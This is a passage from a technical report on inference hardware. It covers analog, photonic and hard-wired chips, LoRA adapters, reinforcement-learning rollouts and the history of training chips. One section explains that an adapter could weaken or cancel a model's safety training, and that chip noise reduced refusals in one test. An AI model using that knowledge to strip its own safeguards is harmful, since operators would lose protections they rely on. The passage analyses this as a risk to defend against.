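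Q.ANT plans to sell systems with the new processor in the second half of 2027. Its chief executive, Michael Förtsch, has acknowledged that a return on investment in running language models is still hard to achieve, according to the analyst firm Jon Peddie Research.

### How much memory and arithmetic stays digital

If attention stays digital, the benefit of putting the weights in analog arrays depends on the length of the text and the number of simultaneous conversations. At each step, a digital chip running Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits reads about 16 gigabytes of weights, however many conversations it is serving, plus a separate cache for each conversation. The table shows how much of the reading and arithmetic the arrays would take over.

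| Use | Cache read at each step | Memory reads avoided | Arithmetic done in the arrays |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation, 8,192 tokens | 1.1 GB | 94% | 79% |
| One conversation, 128,000 tokens | 16.8 GB | 49% | 19% |
| 64 conversations, 8,192 tokens each | 69 GB | 19% | 79% |

Analog chips are therefore most likely to run today's models well when they serve one user with short texts, as on a phone or a robot. In that case the arrays would remove nearly all the memory traffic and most of the digital arithmetic, and a modest digital processor could handle attention. A data-center system handling 64 conversations at once would still need about four-fifths of the memory bandwidth of a fully digital one. With very long texts, it would also need about four-fifths of the digital arithmetic. Models that compress their caches as DeepSeek-V3 does would depend less on conventional memory, but their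 attention would still need digital processors.

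## Fine-tuning a model on the chip that runs it

Companies that deploy a model often want to adjust it to handle their own documents or answer in a certain style. Ordinary fine-tuning does this by training all the weights a little further. On an analog chip that would mean rewriting every memory cell, and on a chip with permanent weights it is impossible. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids both problems by freezing the main weights and training only a pair of small matrices added to the model, together called an adapter.

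### Two small matrices beside a large one

A layer with an adapter computes

y = Wx + B(Ax)

which gives the same result as multiplying x by W + BA. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and the adapter has rank 16. A then condenses the 4,096 inputs to 16 numbers, and B expands those 16 numbers to 4,096 outputs. The adapter has

(16 × 4,096) + (4,096 × 16) = 131,072 trained values

compared with 16.8 million in W, or one for every 128. The saving comes at a price, because BA is a sum of only 16 outer products. An adapter can therefore change the layer's output in only 16 independent directions, while full fine-tuning can use all 4,096.

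LoRA also removes the part of training that suits analog arrays least. If δ is the error at the layer's output, training computes

gradient for B = δ(Ax)ᵀ

gradient for A = (Bᵀδ)xᵀ

error passed back = Wᵀδ + Aᵀ(Bᵀδ)

Training an adapter avoids computing the full-size outer product δxᵀ, which accounts for 2 of the 6 operations per parameter per token. The other 4 use the frozen W, so an array could do them in place. The adapter's own arithmetic adds only about 1%. In principle, an analog chip is therefore better suited to training adapters than whole models. But adapter training still requires the transposed product Wᵀδ, which a chip built only for inference may be unable to compute.

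Running a finished adapter is much easier. The main weights don't change, so the cells don't wear, and the adapter can sit in SRAM, the fast digital memory built into ordinary processors. *PRIMAL* (2026) and *CHIPSMORE* (2026) describe accelerators that hold the frozen weights in analog resistive memory and the adapters in SRAM. Other designs put the frozen weights in read-only memory, which a factory writes once. *ROMA* (2025) pairs a low-precision model in read-only memory with high-precision adapters in SRAM. *BitROM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) fits two weights into each transistor and adds adapters for new tasks. *TOM* (2026) calls LoRA "a conceptually ideal partner" for such memory.

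### Adapters trained for noisy analog chips

An adapter can also help a model tolerate the chip's errors. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (Li, Ferro and colleagues, 2026) simulated phase-change memory (PCM) using measurements from a chip with a million devices. It used hardware-aware training but kept the pretrained weights fixed and trained only the adapter, which learned the new task and the tolerance to noise together.

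The main tests used MobileBERT, a language model with about 25 million parameters, to find answers in short passages of text. The adapters had rank 8 and made up 6.6% of the parameters. The model scored about as well with adapters as with full hardware-aware training: 89.1 and 89.5 out of 100 right after simulated programming, and 85.4 and 85.1 after ten simulated years of drift.

One set of analog weights can also serve several tasks, with a different adapter for each. With eight adapters, MobileBERT averaged 78.8 on the GLUE language tests, the same as the digital model, but two of the individual scores differed widely. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence implies another, the score fell from 66.2 on the digital model to 52.9 on the analog one, little better than guessing. On QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same, it rose from 70.2 to 86.9. Noise can't explain such a rise,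 so the digital and analog figures probably use different measures, and the equal averages are weak evidence that the analog model performs as well as the digital one.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the adapters had rank 16 and made up 0.52% of the parameters, or about 42 million values. The table shows accuracy in percent. The simulated noise was 6.7% in the first four rows and 3% in the last.

| Test | Digital, no adapter | Analog, no adapter | Analog, with adapter |
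|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine benchmarks | 75.2 | 39.8 | 59.7 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 78.9 | 29.5 | 67.7 |
| ARC-e (easy science questions) | 81.1 | 29.4 | 54.7 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 73.9 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
| GSM8K (school math) | 67.6 | 38.0 | 70.7 |

On the nine benchmarks, the adapters recovered a little over half of the accuracy lost to noise. On WinoGrande, a two-choice test, the model still did little better than guessing. The math result looks better than it is because that adapter was trained by reinforcement learning on math problems. The same kind of training raised the digital model to 85.1%, so a gap of 14 points remained. These Llama tests also left out converter errors.

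Li, Ferro and colleagues lowered the noise for the math training because the method compares 16 answers to the same question and rewards the better ones. With 6.7% noise, the answers were often all close to random, so there were no better ones to reward. Reinforcement learning with an adapter therefore needs a model that still works reasonably well on the chip.

Adapters can slow a chip down too. In one simulated layer of 512 by 128 weights, a rank-8 adapter has only 8% as many values as the array. If the array takes 512 nanoseconds per operation, the digital processor running the adapter nearly keeps up, and the layer takes 1.05 times as long as it would without an adapter. If the array takes 128 nanoseconds, the layer takes 2.72 times as long, because the array has to wait for the adapter.

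### Analog and photonic adapters

Lee, whose MIT thesis tested Tiki-Taka in simulation, also proposed putting the adapter in analog memory and explored what this "Analog LoRA" would need to match a digital adapter. Wear is less of an obstacle than in pretraining. The Llama adapter for the nine benchmarks took 6,470 optimizer steps, so cells that survive a million writes could go through about 150 such runs at one write per step. Uneven steps and coarse write granularity are harder to overcome, because the adapter's cells have to record small updates, as in full analog training. Keeping the adapter digital avoids both problems and takes little extra memory.

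On photonic chips, how much an adapter helps depends on how the chip holds its weights. If the weights are stored in phase-change material, freezing them avoids rewriting them, as it does in a crossbar. An adapter helps less on a chip like the one Ren and colleagues built, which loads a large model tile by tile. The chip's controller can add BA to W digitally and load the sum, so the adapter adds no optical work. If the adapter runs separately in light, a 16 × 16 chip needs 512 more tiles for the layer described above, on top of 65,536 for W. Training the adapter optically would be a bigger step, because that one adapter has 512 times as many values as there are weights on the chip that Ren and colleagues trained.

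### Taalas HC1: a model fixed in silicon

A hard-wired chip is the extreme case of weight-stationary design. In February 2026 the Toronto startup Taalas presented HC1, a chip with Llama 3.1 8B hard-wired into it. AMD completed its purchase of Taalas in November, according to Park Ji-eun (2026) of the Korean news site iNews24.

HC1 is a digital chip, so it has none of the noise and drift described above. The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) describes the design from interviews with the company. The weights are in mask ROM, a read-only memory whose contents the factory sets through the chip's wiring. A single transistor stores a 4-bit weight and multiplies by it, though Taalas keeps the method secret. SRAM on the same chip holds the key-value cache and any adapters. Replacing the model requires a new chip, but only two of its metal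 layers have to change, and Taalas says it can turn a model's weights into working cards in two months.

Taalas's chief executive, Bajic, reports a speed of 17,000 tokens a second for each user in *The path to ubiquitous AI*. The public demonstration chatbot reached almost 16,000 in a test for heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*. Bajic acknowledges that compressing the weights to 3 and 6 bits lowered the quality of the answers.

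With HC1, adapters are the only quick way to change what the model has learned. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, a newsletter by a contractor who worked on fine-tuning for Taalas, says that large adapters can sit on top of the fixed weights. However, they take up space that the cache could use. At equal precision, a rank-16 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B uses as much memory as the cache for 640 tokens.

### Loading an adapter is not the same as training one

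A chip that accepts adapters doesn't necessarily train them. Loading an adapter means copying numbers into memory, while training one takes a backward pass, stored activations and an optimizer. Descriptions of these chips often don't distinguish the two. Bajic writes that HC1 has "support for fine-tuning via low-rank adapters", and heise online writes that fine-tuning "can be done" this way, but neither says where the training happens. Li, Ferro and colleagues use the phrase "on-chip adaptation", although they trained all their Llama adapters on a single graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. In their procedure, a digital computer trains the adapter and the analog system then loads it.

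The memory needed for activations is a large part of the difference. To compute the gradients for A, a chip has to keep the input of every adapted layer until the backward pass. In Llama 3.1 8B, the distinct inputs come to about 852,000 values per token, 13 times as many as the key-value cache stores. At 16 bits per value, the inputs for a text of 2,048 tokens would take up about 3.5 gigabytes, not counting other intermediate results. Using a smaller adapter hardly reduces the memory needed. When Li, Ferro and colleagues cut MobileBERT's adapters from rank 16 to rank 1, the number of trained values fell from 3.27 million to 0.20 million, but the graphics chip still used 32.9 gigabytes, part of it for simulating the analog hardware.

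Training adapters on the inference chip also makes little economic sense. The Llama run for the nine benchmarks used at most 106 million tokens. At 4 operations per parameter per token, that is about 3.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, one thirty-millionth of 10²⁶. A digital chip sustaining 400 trillion operations per second could finish the run in under three hours, or somewhat longer if it also had to simulate noise. Every compatible inference chip could then load the result.

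The better arguments for training on the chip are privacy, since personal data could stay on the device, and a closer fit to one chip's faults. But a small adapter can correct little of the programming error, which is close to random and so spreads over all 4,096 directions of a large matrix. The best possible rank-16 correction would remove less than 2% of the total squared error. Li, Ferro and colleagues suggest that adapting to hardware may be "inherently a low-rank problem", but their results support this only in the sense that a small change can make a model more tolerant of noise. An adapter does better against faults that many cells share. Cutting the simulated converters from 8 to 6 bits lowered MobileBERT's score after ten years of drift to 60.8, and a retrained adapter brought it back to 74.2.

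A buyer who hears that a chip "supports fine-tuning" should therefore ask which device computes the gradients for A and B. If a server computes them, the buyer knows only that the chip can load an adapter.

### Whole models in fixed analog hardware

Wright and colleagues propose going further than HC1 by using fixed analog devices in which physical processes perform most or all of a model's computation. In their main example, a model with a trillion parameters would be a rod of structured glass one millimeter square and one meter long. Tiny variations in how the glass bends light would encode the parameters, and laser pulses passing through the rod would do the computing. They estimate that one pass through the model would use about 100 microjoules, compared with about one joule on digital chips. They present this as a rough physics calculation, and nobody has built such a device.

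Giving up programmability saves space. Wright and colleagues cite a comparison in which programmable memory cells are more than ten times as large as read-only ones. But all the training has to happen beforehand, in a digital simulation of the device. Simulating light in a complicated piece of glass can take far more computation than multiplying matrices, so these chips would probably make training more dependent on large digital computers.

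Fine-tuning would also be harder than on HC1. A standard adapter takes each layer's input and adds to its output, but here light crosses the whole network in one pass, so an adapter can't reach the layers in between. Wright and colleagues suggest adding small digital networks before and after the device, or making a small fraction of its parameters reprogrammable. Either approach would also have to compensate for manufacturing differences between copies, so each copy might need its own tuning.

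### What an adapter can change in a model's behavior

An adapter can change the model's behavior while W stays frozen, because the output depends on W + BA. Training 0.52% of the digital Llama's parameters raised its math score from 67.6% to 85.1%. Developers use the same methods, further training on examples and reinforcement learning, to teach models to refuse harmful requests, so an adapter can strengthen or weaken those refusals. If safety training changed each weight matrix by a sum of 16 outer products, a rank-16 adapter could in principle cancel that change exactly. Real safety training need not have such a simple form, but an adapter can change the behavior without reversing every weight change.

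Safety training can also weaken by accident. In tests by Büchel and colleagues, simulated chip noise appeared to make Phi-3-mini refuse fewer harmful requests. The nine benchmarks used by Li, Ferro and colleagues test knowledge and reasoning. A developer could use an adapter to restore a model's scores on such tests and not notice that the model now refuses less often, so refusals need to be tested separately, with the adapted model running on the chip.

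Adapters are less suited to adding abilities that the base model lacks. One sign of this is that the math training failed to get started at high noise, because every answer was poor and reinforcement learning had nothing to build on. A hard-wired 8-billion-parameter model with an adapter may become much better at a narrow task, but that is little reason to expect it to match a frontier model in general.

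Wright and colleagues, who say they are far from experts in AI safety, see both advantages and risks in fixed hardware. Models that can't learn after manufacture might be easier to regulate, because each new generation would pass through a factory and people could test it first. Fixed weights also leave less room for malicious changes. But operators would find it hard to correct dangerous behavior discovered later, and damage or aging could change how a device behaves.

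Adapter memory weakens the advantages of fixed weights but makes flaws easier to correct. The maker of a hard-wired chip can send out an adapter that repairs a flaw in the model's safety training, but anyone who can clear the adapter memory can undo the repair, and anyone who can write to it can add their own adapter. How far fixed weights protect a model's safety training therefore depends on who controls that memory. A maker could, for example, build the chip to accept only adapters with the maker's digital signature.

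## Training work that inference chips can do without backpropagation

An inference chip can load a new adapter but usually cannot train one, because it has no backward pass. It can still do some training work, since developers now produce much of their later training data by running models, and a few training methods use only forward passes.

### Generating answers for reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning and coding. The model generates answers to problems, a program or another model scores them, and the trainer changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In GRPO, a common version, the model answers each problem several times, and the trainer compares each score with the average for that problem. Generating the answers is ordinary inference, and only the weight change needs backpropagation.

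Generating tokens usually takes longer than training on them, even when it requires fewer operations. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that the model has to generate an answer one token at a time, while the trainer processes the finished answer all at once. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes 6, so generation accounts for a quarter of the total operations if the trainer uses every token once.

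The table gives measured shares from *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), *EfficientRollout* (2026), *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) and *History Rhymes* (2025).

| Source | Setting | Generation's share of the time |
|---|---|---|
| *CantoneseLLM v2* | First stage, 8 and 30 billion parameters | 37% and 23% |
| *EfficientRollout* | 7 billion parameters | 58% to 71% |
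| *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts* | Two training setups | 65% to 72% |
| *CantoneseLLM v2* | Second stage, answers of up to 16,384 tokens | 81% and 87% |
| *History Rhymes* | Code and math, answers of up to 16,000 tokens | 84% and 91% |
| *History Rhymes* | Answers of up to 32,000 tokens or more | Over 95% |

Generation does not always take the most time, as the top row shows. In that first stage, the larger model spent more time updating weights than writing answers, and the balance shifted only when its answers grew longer. In other cases, generation's share of the time depends on the task, the model's size and how long scoring takes, according to the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026).

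Memory bandwidth is the main limit on generation, as *SortedRL* (2026) points out, because the chip keeps reloading the weights and the key-value cache. By the earlier estimate for Llama 3.1 8B, a weight-stationary chip avoids 94% of these reads with one short conversation but only 19% with 64. Reinforcement learning runs many conversations at once, which seems to favor digital chips, but most of the conversations end early. *EfficientRollout* timed one step in which 99% of the answers were finished within 30 seconds and the last took about 123, so the system spent three-quarters of the time waiting for fewer than 1% of the answers. A chip that is very fast for a single user would help most during that wait. At its stated 17,000 tokens a second, Taalas's HC1 would write a 16,384-token answer in about one second, if its cache could hold it.

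Faster generation can only speed up a training step so much, because the update still takes as long as before. In *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts*, making generation 1.77 times faster made the whole step only 1.41 times faster.

### Generators away from the training cluster

Many developers already generate answers on one set of chips and train on another. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes separate pools of graphics chips for generation and training, with a fast link that sends new weights from the trainer to the generators. In *TensorHub* (2026), Ye, Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance split the work between two data centers. Sixteen training chips in one updated a 9-billion-parameter model, and eight inference-optimized chips in the other generated the answers. A training step took 60 seconds. The first pair of generating chips waited 2.5 seconds for new weights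 to arrive, and the rest then copied them locally in 0.45 seconds. ByteDance uses the transfer system in production.

In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) went further and let volunteers around the world generate the answers. A central cluster updated the 32-billion-parameter model and sent out the new weights, 62 gigabytes that took 14 minutes on average to transmit. By the time a volunteer's answers came back, the cluster had completed two or more further training steps. In tests on a smaller model, delays of up to four steps did no visible harm. The final model improved only slightly, from 76.6 to 78.8 on the AIME 2024 math competition and from 66.1 to 67.8 on a coding test, so the run is better evidence that the division of labor works than that it produces large gains. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*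 (2026) describes a similar platform, grail, on which scattered machines generate answers and one central trainer updates the model.

Jaghouar and colleagues put the volunteers' computation at 4 to 4.5 times the trainer's. Generating a token takes 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes 6, so the volunteers would have had to generate at least 12 tokens for each one the trainer used. The system did discard many answers, because GRPO has nothing to compare when the model always solves or always fails a problem. But the ratio may partly reflect what the volunteers' machines could have computed rather than what they did compute, since generation leaves much of a graphics chip's arithmetic capacity idle.

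### What an analog generator would need

All of these generators were digital. An analog chip could replace them only if it could accept new weights as often as the trainer produces them. Ye and colleagues put that interval at a few minutes to a few tens of minutes. The IBM resistive cells described earlier look fast and durable enough. Writing a 512 × 512 array one cell at a time takes about 0.17 seconds at 11 pulses per cell and 60 nanoseconds per pulse, plus the time for the reads that check each pulse. If all the arrays write at once, a whole model could be ready within seconds. New weights every ten minutes would mean about 1,000 writes per cell each week. Resistive cells can survive that for years, but flash cells rated for 10,000 writes would last about ten weeks.

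Precision is the harder problem. Jaghouar and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0000003 and made eight optimizer steps between versions. If each step moves a weight by no more than the learning rate, as is typical of AdamW, a weight changes by at most 0.0000024 from one version to the next. In the earlier example of a model retrained for analog cells, the programming error was 0.0012, which is 500 times as large. The training changes would still have some effect, because they are coordinated across many weights while programming errors are random. But each reprogramming would mainly replace one set of errors with another.

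Training only an adapter avoids this, because the trainer can send each new version to the generator's digital memory. The same method would work for a hard-wired chip like HC1.

The generator also has to behave like the model the trainer is updating. GRPO weights each token by the ratio between its probability under the current model and under the model that wrote it. If a noisy chip gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the trainer's clean copy gives it 0.2, the correct ratio is 0.67, but a trainer that ignores the noise uses 1. Jaghouar and colleagues found even the probabilities reported by digital inference software too unstable, so they recalculated them on the central cluster. Recalculating corrects the trainer's own figures, but it doesn't recover the probabilities a noisy chip actually used.

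Volunteers could not simply have used analog chips either, because the noise would probably have made them fail the project's check. The project confirmed that volunteers had run the right model by comparing a fingerprint of its internal results with a recalculation, which reliably detects models with reduced precision. A company using its own chips could skip this check.

### Synthetic data and distillation

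Developers also run models to write training text for other models, or for a later version of the same one. In distillation, which Büchel and colleagues used to prepare models for analog chips, a student model learns from a teacher's text or next-token probabilities. The teacher's part is all inference. If the teacher uses T parameters per token and the student S, and the student trains once on everything the teacher writes,

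inference share of operations = 2T / (2T + 6S)

The teacher's share of the computation is a quarter when the two models are the same size and half when the teacher is three times as large. It is 67% for a teacher that uses 49 billion parameters per token, like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and a student with 8 billion. It was a third in the procedure Büchel and colleagues used.

This work suits weight-stationary chips better than reinforcement learning does, because the teacher doesn't change and nobody has to reprogram the chip between steps. A student that learns only from text also doesn't need the teacher's exact probabilities. Even a hard-wired chip can do it. A single HC1 generating 17,000 tokens a second would take about two weeks to produce the 20 billion tokens that Büchel and colleagues used. Its teacher would be a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, however, which would limit the quality of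 the text. Noise on an analog chip lowers the quality further, unless the developer can check the results, as with math answers or code.

### Estimating a gradient from two forward passes

A chip can also contribute to training without ever computing a backward pass. The method perturbs all the weights W along a random direction z, measures the loss L on both sides, and uses the difference to estimate the gradient:

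gradient estimate = [L(W + εz) − L(W − εz)] / (2ε) × z

Here ε is the size of the perturbation. For example, if two weights have a true gradient of (3, 1) and z is (1, −1), the slope along z is 3 − 1 = 2, and the estimate is (2, −2). If z is (1, 1), the slope is 4, and the estimate is (4, 4). Both estimates are wrong, but their average is the true gradient, (3, 1).

The errors arise because each measurement gives one number, and the method has to divide it among all the weights. In the example, the estimate for the second weight was −2 or 4 instead of 1, because the first weight's gradient got mixed in. With a million weights, each estimate picks up noise from 999,999 others. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, give the exact size of the error when the loss is locally a straight slope. For n weights and N random directions drawn from a bell curve,

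average squared error = (n + 1)/N × (size of the gradient)²

Estimating the gradient for one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix from 1,000 random directions produces noise about 130 times as large as the gradient. Reducing the noise to the size of the gradient would take about 17 million directions, with two forward passes for each. Backpropagation gets the gradient for the batch from a backward pass that takes about as much compute as two forward passes.

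Training can make progress even with very noisy gradient estimates, because the errors in successive steps point in random directions and partly cancel, while the contributions from the true gradient add up. However, the noise means that training needs smaller steps and more of them.

### Fine-tuning and pretraining with evolution strategies

In 2023 Malladi and colleagues applied the two-sided estimate to language models in a method called MeZO. It uses one random direction per update and needs little more memory than inference because it stores no activations for a backward pass. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) note in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* that papers on MeZO and its successors report results comparable to full fine-tuning but do not address pretraining.

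Evolution strategies run many copies of a model, each with its own perturbation of the weights, and score each copy. The update is the average of the perturbations, weighted by score. Qiu and colleagues applied this to all the weights of a language model in 2025 and outperformed GRPO on an arithmetic puzzle. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes their results as competitive with reinforcement learning across many domains, and the title of *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) makes a similar claim. But *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) says Qiu and colleagues did not thoroughly study how the model degrades as training continues. If the method matches GRPO on the trained task but damages other abilities, it would be a poor substitute for GRPO.

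Large populations used to be slow because every member needed its own copy of the weights. Sarkar and colleagues solved this with EGGROLL, which gives each perturbation the same form as a small adapter:

(W + σE)x = Wx + σA(Bᵀx)

A and B can be single columns of random numbers, and σ sets the size of the perturbation. All members share the product Wx, and the extra work is small, so EGGROLL reaches up to 91% of the speed of plain inference. Kaya and Hashemi calculate that, for a matrix 4,096 wide, the simplification raises the squared error by only 0.098%.

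With equal hardware and time, EGGROLL brought a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 35% on the arithmetic puzzle, compared with 23% for GRPO. It also improved a 14-billion-parameter model from 13% to 30% on AIME 2024 after 12 hours on 32 graphics chips. Both models were recurrent, so they had no key-value cache, which left memory for many more population members. On Qwen transformers, EGGROLL performed about as well as GRPO.

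Kaya and Hashemi then cut the number of forward passes per perturbation from two to one. Their version, LOO-ROLL, compares each perturbation's score with the average score of the others. On the MATH-500 problems, a 14-billion-parameter transformer reached 52.8% with LOO-ROLL and 44.7% with EGGROLL after about 29 hours on two graphics chips.

Pretraining takes much more compute. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small recurrent network from scratch to predict text one character at a time, with 8-bit weights and up to 1,048,576 population members. It reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte, against 3.58 for a transformer trained by backpropagation on batches of the same size. But training it took about 180 times as many GPU-hours, and the transformer was trained with plain gradient descent instead of the better optimizers developers normally choose. With a population of two, comparable to MeZO,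 the result was significantly worse.

### FFzero: training one layer at a time

Another way to reduce the noise is to estimate fewer weights at once. Guo, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Local learning for stable backpropagation-free neural network training towards physical learning*, do this with a method called FFzero:

1. Before training, they assign each class a fixed target direction in every layer.
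2. They perturb the weights of one layer and measure whether its output moves closer to the target for the correct class.
3. They update that layer with the two-sided estimate, freeze it when its training is finished, and go on to the next.

Adding layers therefore doesn't increase the number of weights in any one estimate. In tests on MNIST digits and pictures of clothing, networks with up to ten hidden layers kept most of their accuracy. When the researchers perturbed all the layers together, accuracy fell toward random guessing as the networks became deeper. FFzero was still less accurate than backpropagation, and its largest fully connected network had only about 170,000 weights. The photonic version, with two optical grids of 784 inputs each, was simulated. Physical photonic chips have learned from perturbations too, but the experiment described earlier trained only two weights.

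Layer-by-layer training has gone further on physical hardware when a digital computer supplies the gradients. In *Training deep physical neural networks with local physical information bottleneck*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained each layer digitally, loaded it onto a chip of resistive cells, and used the chip's measured outputs to train the next layer. Accuracy on MNIST was 96.3%, compared with 94.0% for a network trained entirely in software and then copied to the chip. When a converter broke, accuracy fell to 73.5%, and retraining the later layers brought it back above 90%. This is a practical way to correct one chip's faults, but it still depends on digital training.

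### Forward-only training on analog and hard-wired chips

Perturbing a weight in a crossbar array means writing to its cell. Kaya and Hashemi used perturbations of about 0.001 per weight in their reward-based runs, and raising this to 0.004 cut the average reward by 70% to 100% in their smaller models. A programming error of 0.0012 would be larger than the intended perturbation. Wear would also be a problem. EGGROLL's run on a 7-billion-parameter model made 260 updates with up to 8,192 perturbations each, which would require up to about 2.1 million writes per cell if one array had to hold every perturbation in turn.

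EGGROLL's adapter form removes most of these writes. The array computes Wx for every population member, and digital circuits add that member's perturbation. Only the update changes the array, so the same run would take 260 writes per cell. EGGROLL would also reduce the digital arithmetic that limits hybrid training, because it forms one outer product for every perturbation, while backpropagation forms one for every token. If each perturbation produces one 5,000-token answer, the update takes about one five-thousandth as much arithmetic as the forward passes. The system would still need to store updates smaller than one write step digitally.

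The chip's fixed errors matter less here than in other kinds of training, because both measurements include them and the estimate reflects the chip as it is. Random noise is more harmful. With ε at 0.001, an error of 0.001 in the difference between the two losses changes the estimated slope by 0.5. Averaging over more text reduces this error but takes more computation.

For pretraining, the 3.6-fold energy advantage that Büchel and colleagues estimated for analog inference does not come close to offsetting a 180-fold overhead. That overhead would probably rise for larger models, since the noise grows with the number of weights.

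Training only an adapter is more plausible. Sarkar and colleagues cite earlier work that applied evolution strategies directly to adapters. A rank-16 adapter has 1/128 as many values as a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, so the relative squared error of its gradient estimate is 128 times smaller for the same number of directions. The main weights never change, and the chip needs neither a transposed product nor memory for activations. If a hard-wired chip can switch quickly between adapters, software alone could let it train them, though slowly. None of the evolution-strategy runs described here used such a chip.

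Generating answers takes up most of the hours in many reinforcement-learning runs, whether or not a rule counts it as training compute. Developers already routinely separate generation from the weight updates, so a good enough inference chip could take it over without any new training method. The chip would still depend on a digital cluster to pretrain the model and to update its weights using the scored answers.

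## Judging whether an inference-only chip will gain training

Google, Amazon, Huawei, Habana and Meta all began with chips for inference, and each had a training chip within about three years. If makers of analog and photonic chips did the same, today's inference-only products would soon have successors that can train models. Whether that is likely depends on what the early digital chips lacked for training and how their makers added it.

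### Google's first TPU left training out

In 2013 Google projected that three minutes of voice search a day per user would force it to double its data centers. It responded with an urgent project to build its own inference chip, and bought ordinary graphics chips for training (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017, *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*). The goal was ten times the performance per dollar of graphics chips. Engineers designed, built and installed the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) in 15 months, and it entered service in 2015.

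The TPU's designers saved time and energy by leaving out features. The chip multiplied 8-bit integers, which takes about a sixth of the energy and chip area of multiplying 16-bit floating-point numbers. Floating-point numbers carry their own scale, so one format can hold both very large and very small values. During use, the chip read its weight memory but never wrote to it. Fixed circuits applied the nonlinear functions. Each TPU was a card in a server and had no direct link to other TPUs.

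All of this hindered training but not inference, where the TPU was on average 15 to 30 times as fast as the processors and graphics chips of its day.

### The second TPU added it

Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, recalls that by late 2014, while the first TPU was still at the factory, the team realized that training capacity was limiting how many models Google could produce. "People thought a training chip would be too complicated to build," he writes in his slides. The team decided to build one anyway, along with a supercomputer made of such chips. Because the schedule was tight, it planned to invent only what was necessary.

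*Google's Training Chips Revealed* (Norrie, Patil and colleagues, 2020) lists five ways training is harder than inference. It takes more computation, more memory, wider number formats and more programmability, and the work is harder to divide among chips. The second TPU, which entered service in 2017, addressed all five.

| | First TPU (2015) | Second TPU (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers multiplied | 8-bit integers | 16-bit floating point (BF16), with 32-bit sums |
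| Peak speed per chip | 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second | About 45 trillion 16-bit operations a second |
| Main memory | 8 GB of ordinary memory for weights | 16 GB of high-bandwidth memory, open to the whole chip |
| Nonlinear functions and similar steps | Fixed circuits | Programmable vector unit |
| Links to other chips | None | Four, at about 500 gigabits a second each |
| Largest system | One chip per card | 256 linked chips |

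The second TPU's matrix unit was still weight-stationary, but engineers added the option of using the stationary numbers in transposed form, which backpropagation requires. A weight-stationary layout therefore does not in itself prevent training.

The chip's new number format was also already in use in Google's software, which saved space by storing only the upper 16 bits of 32-bit numbers. The chip multiplied numbers in that form and added the products in 32 bits, which matched the software's results.

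The links between chips mattered as much for training as the arithmetic on each chip. A single second-generation chip would have needed 60 to 400 days to train one of Google's production models. With the work divided perfectly among 256 chips, training would have taken between six hours and a day and a half.

Programmability was useful even before the TPU was finished, because a design with fixed circuits would have been out of date by the time the chip was released. In 2015 a new technique called batch normalization, which rescales the signals within a network, made training so much faster that the TPU had to support it. The engineers widened the vector unit and added a square-root operation.

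The changes that let Google's second TPU train models as well as run them cut peak speed per chip to about half that of the first, though each operation handled wider numbers. The first TPU itself never gained training, and its successor came roughly two and a half years after Google decided to build it. The third version kept the design, with twice as many matrix units per core and systems of 1,024 chips.

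### Amazon, Huawei, Habana and Meta

The other four companies added much the same things.

| Company | Inference chip | Training chip | Gap | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Inferentia, in service December 2019 | Trainium, in service October 2022 | Just under three years | High-bandwidth memory, 32-bit formats, stochastic rounding in hardware |
| Huawei | Ascend 310, October 2018 | Ascend 910, August 2019 | Ten months | High-bandwidth memory, links between chips, about 30 times the 16-bit speed |
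| Habana, later part of Intel | Goya, September 2018 | Gaudi, June 2019 | Nine months | High-bandwidth memory, ten Ethernet ports on the chip |
| Meta | MTIA, announced May 2023 | MTIA 300, announced March 2026 | Just under three years | High-bandwidth memory, network links in the chip package |

Meta's chip trains the models that rank posts and advertisements, a smaller job than training a frontier language model. In all four cases, as at Google, the company introduced a separate chip for training rather than upgrading the old one.

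The gaps reflect the companies' plans more than the difficulty of the work. Designing a chip usually takes more than a year, so Huawei and Habana must have worked on their inference and training chips at the same time. Huawei presented both of its chips on the same day. If a company knows how to build digital accelerators, the fact that it has only an inference chip on the market is little help in predicting when its training chip will arrive.

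Amazon's inference and training chips are similar. Inferentia2, released in 2023 for inference, has the same type of core as Trainium and the same 32 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. The two differ mainly in how they connect to other chips and in their marketed use. For digital chips, then, the specifications are a better guide than the product name to whether an inference chip will gain training.

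### Chips that stayed with inference

More recently, several companies have built chips only for inference. Groq's first chip has about 230 megabytes of very fast memory and no external memory. This suits quick answers but is far too little for training, because the 84 terabytes of activations in the earlier textbook example would fill about 365,000 such chips. In 2024, Etched announced Sohu, a chip that runs only transformers. Taalas went furthest by fixing a single model in silicon.

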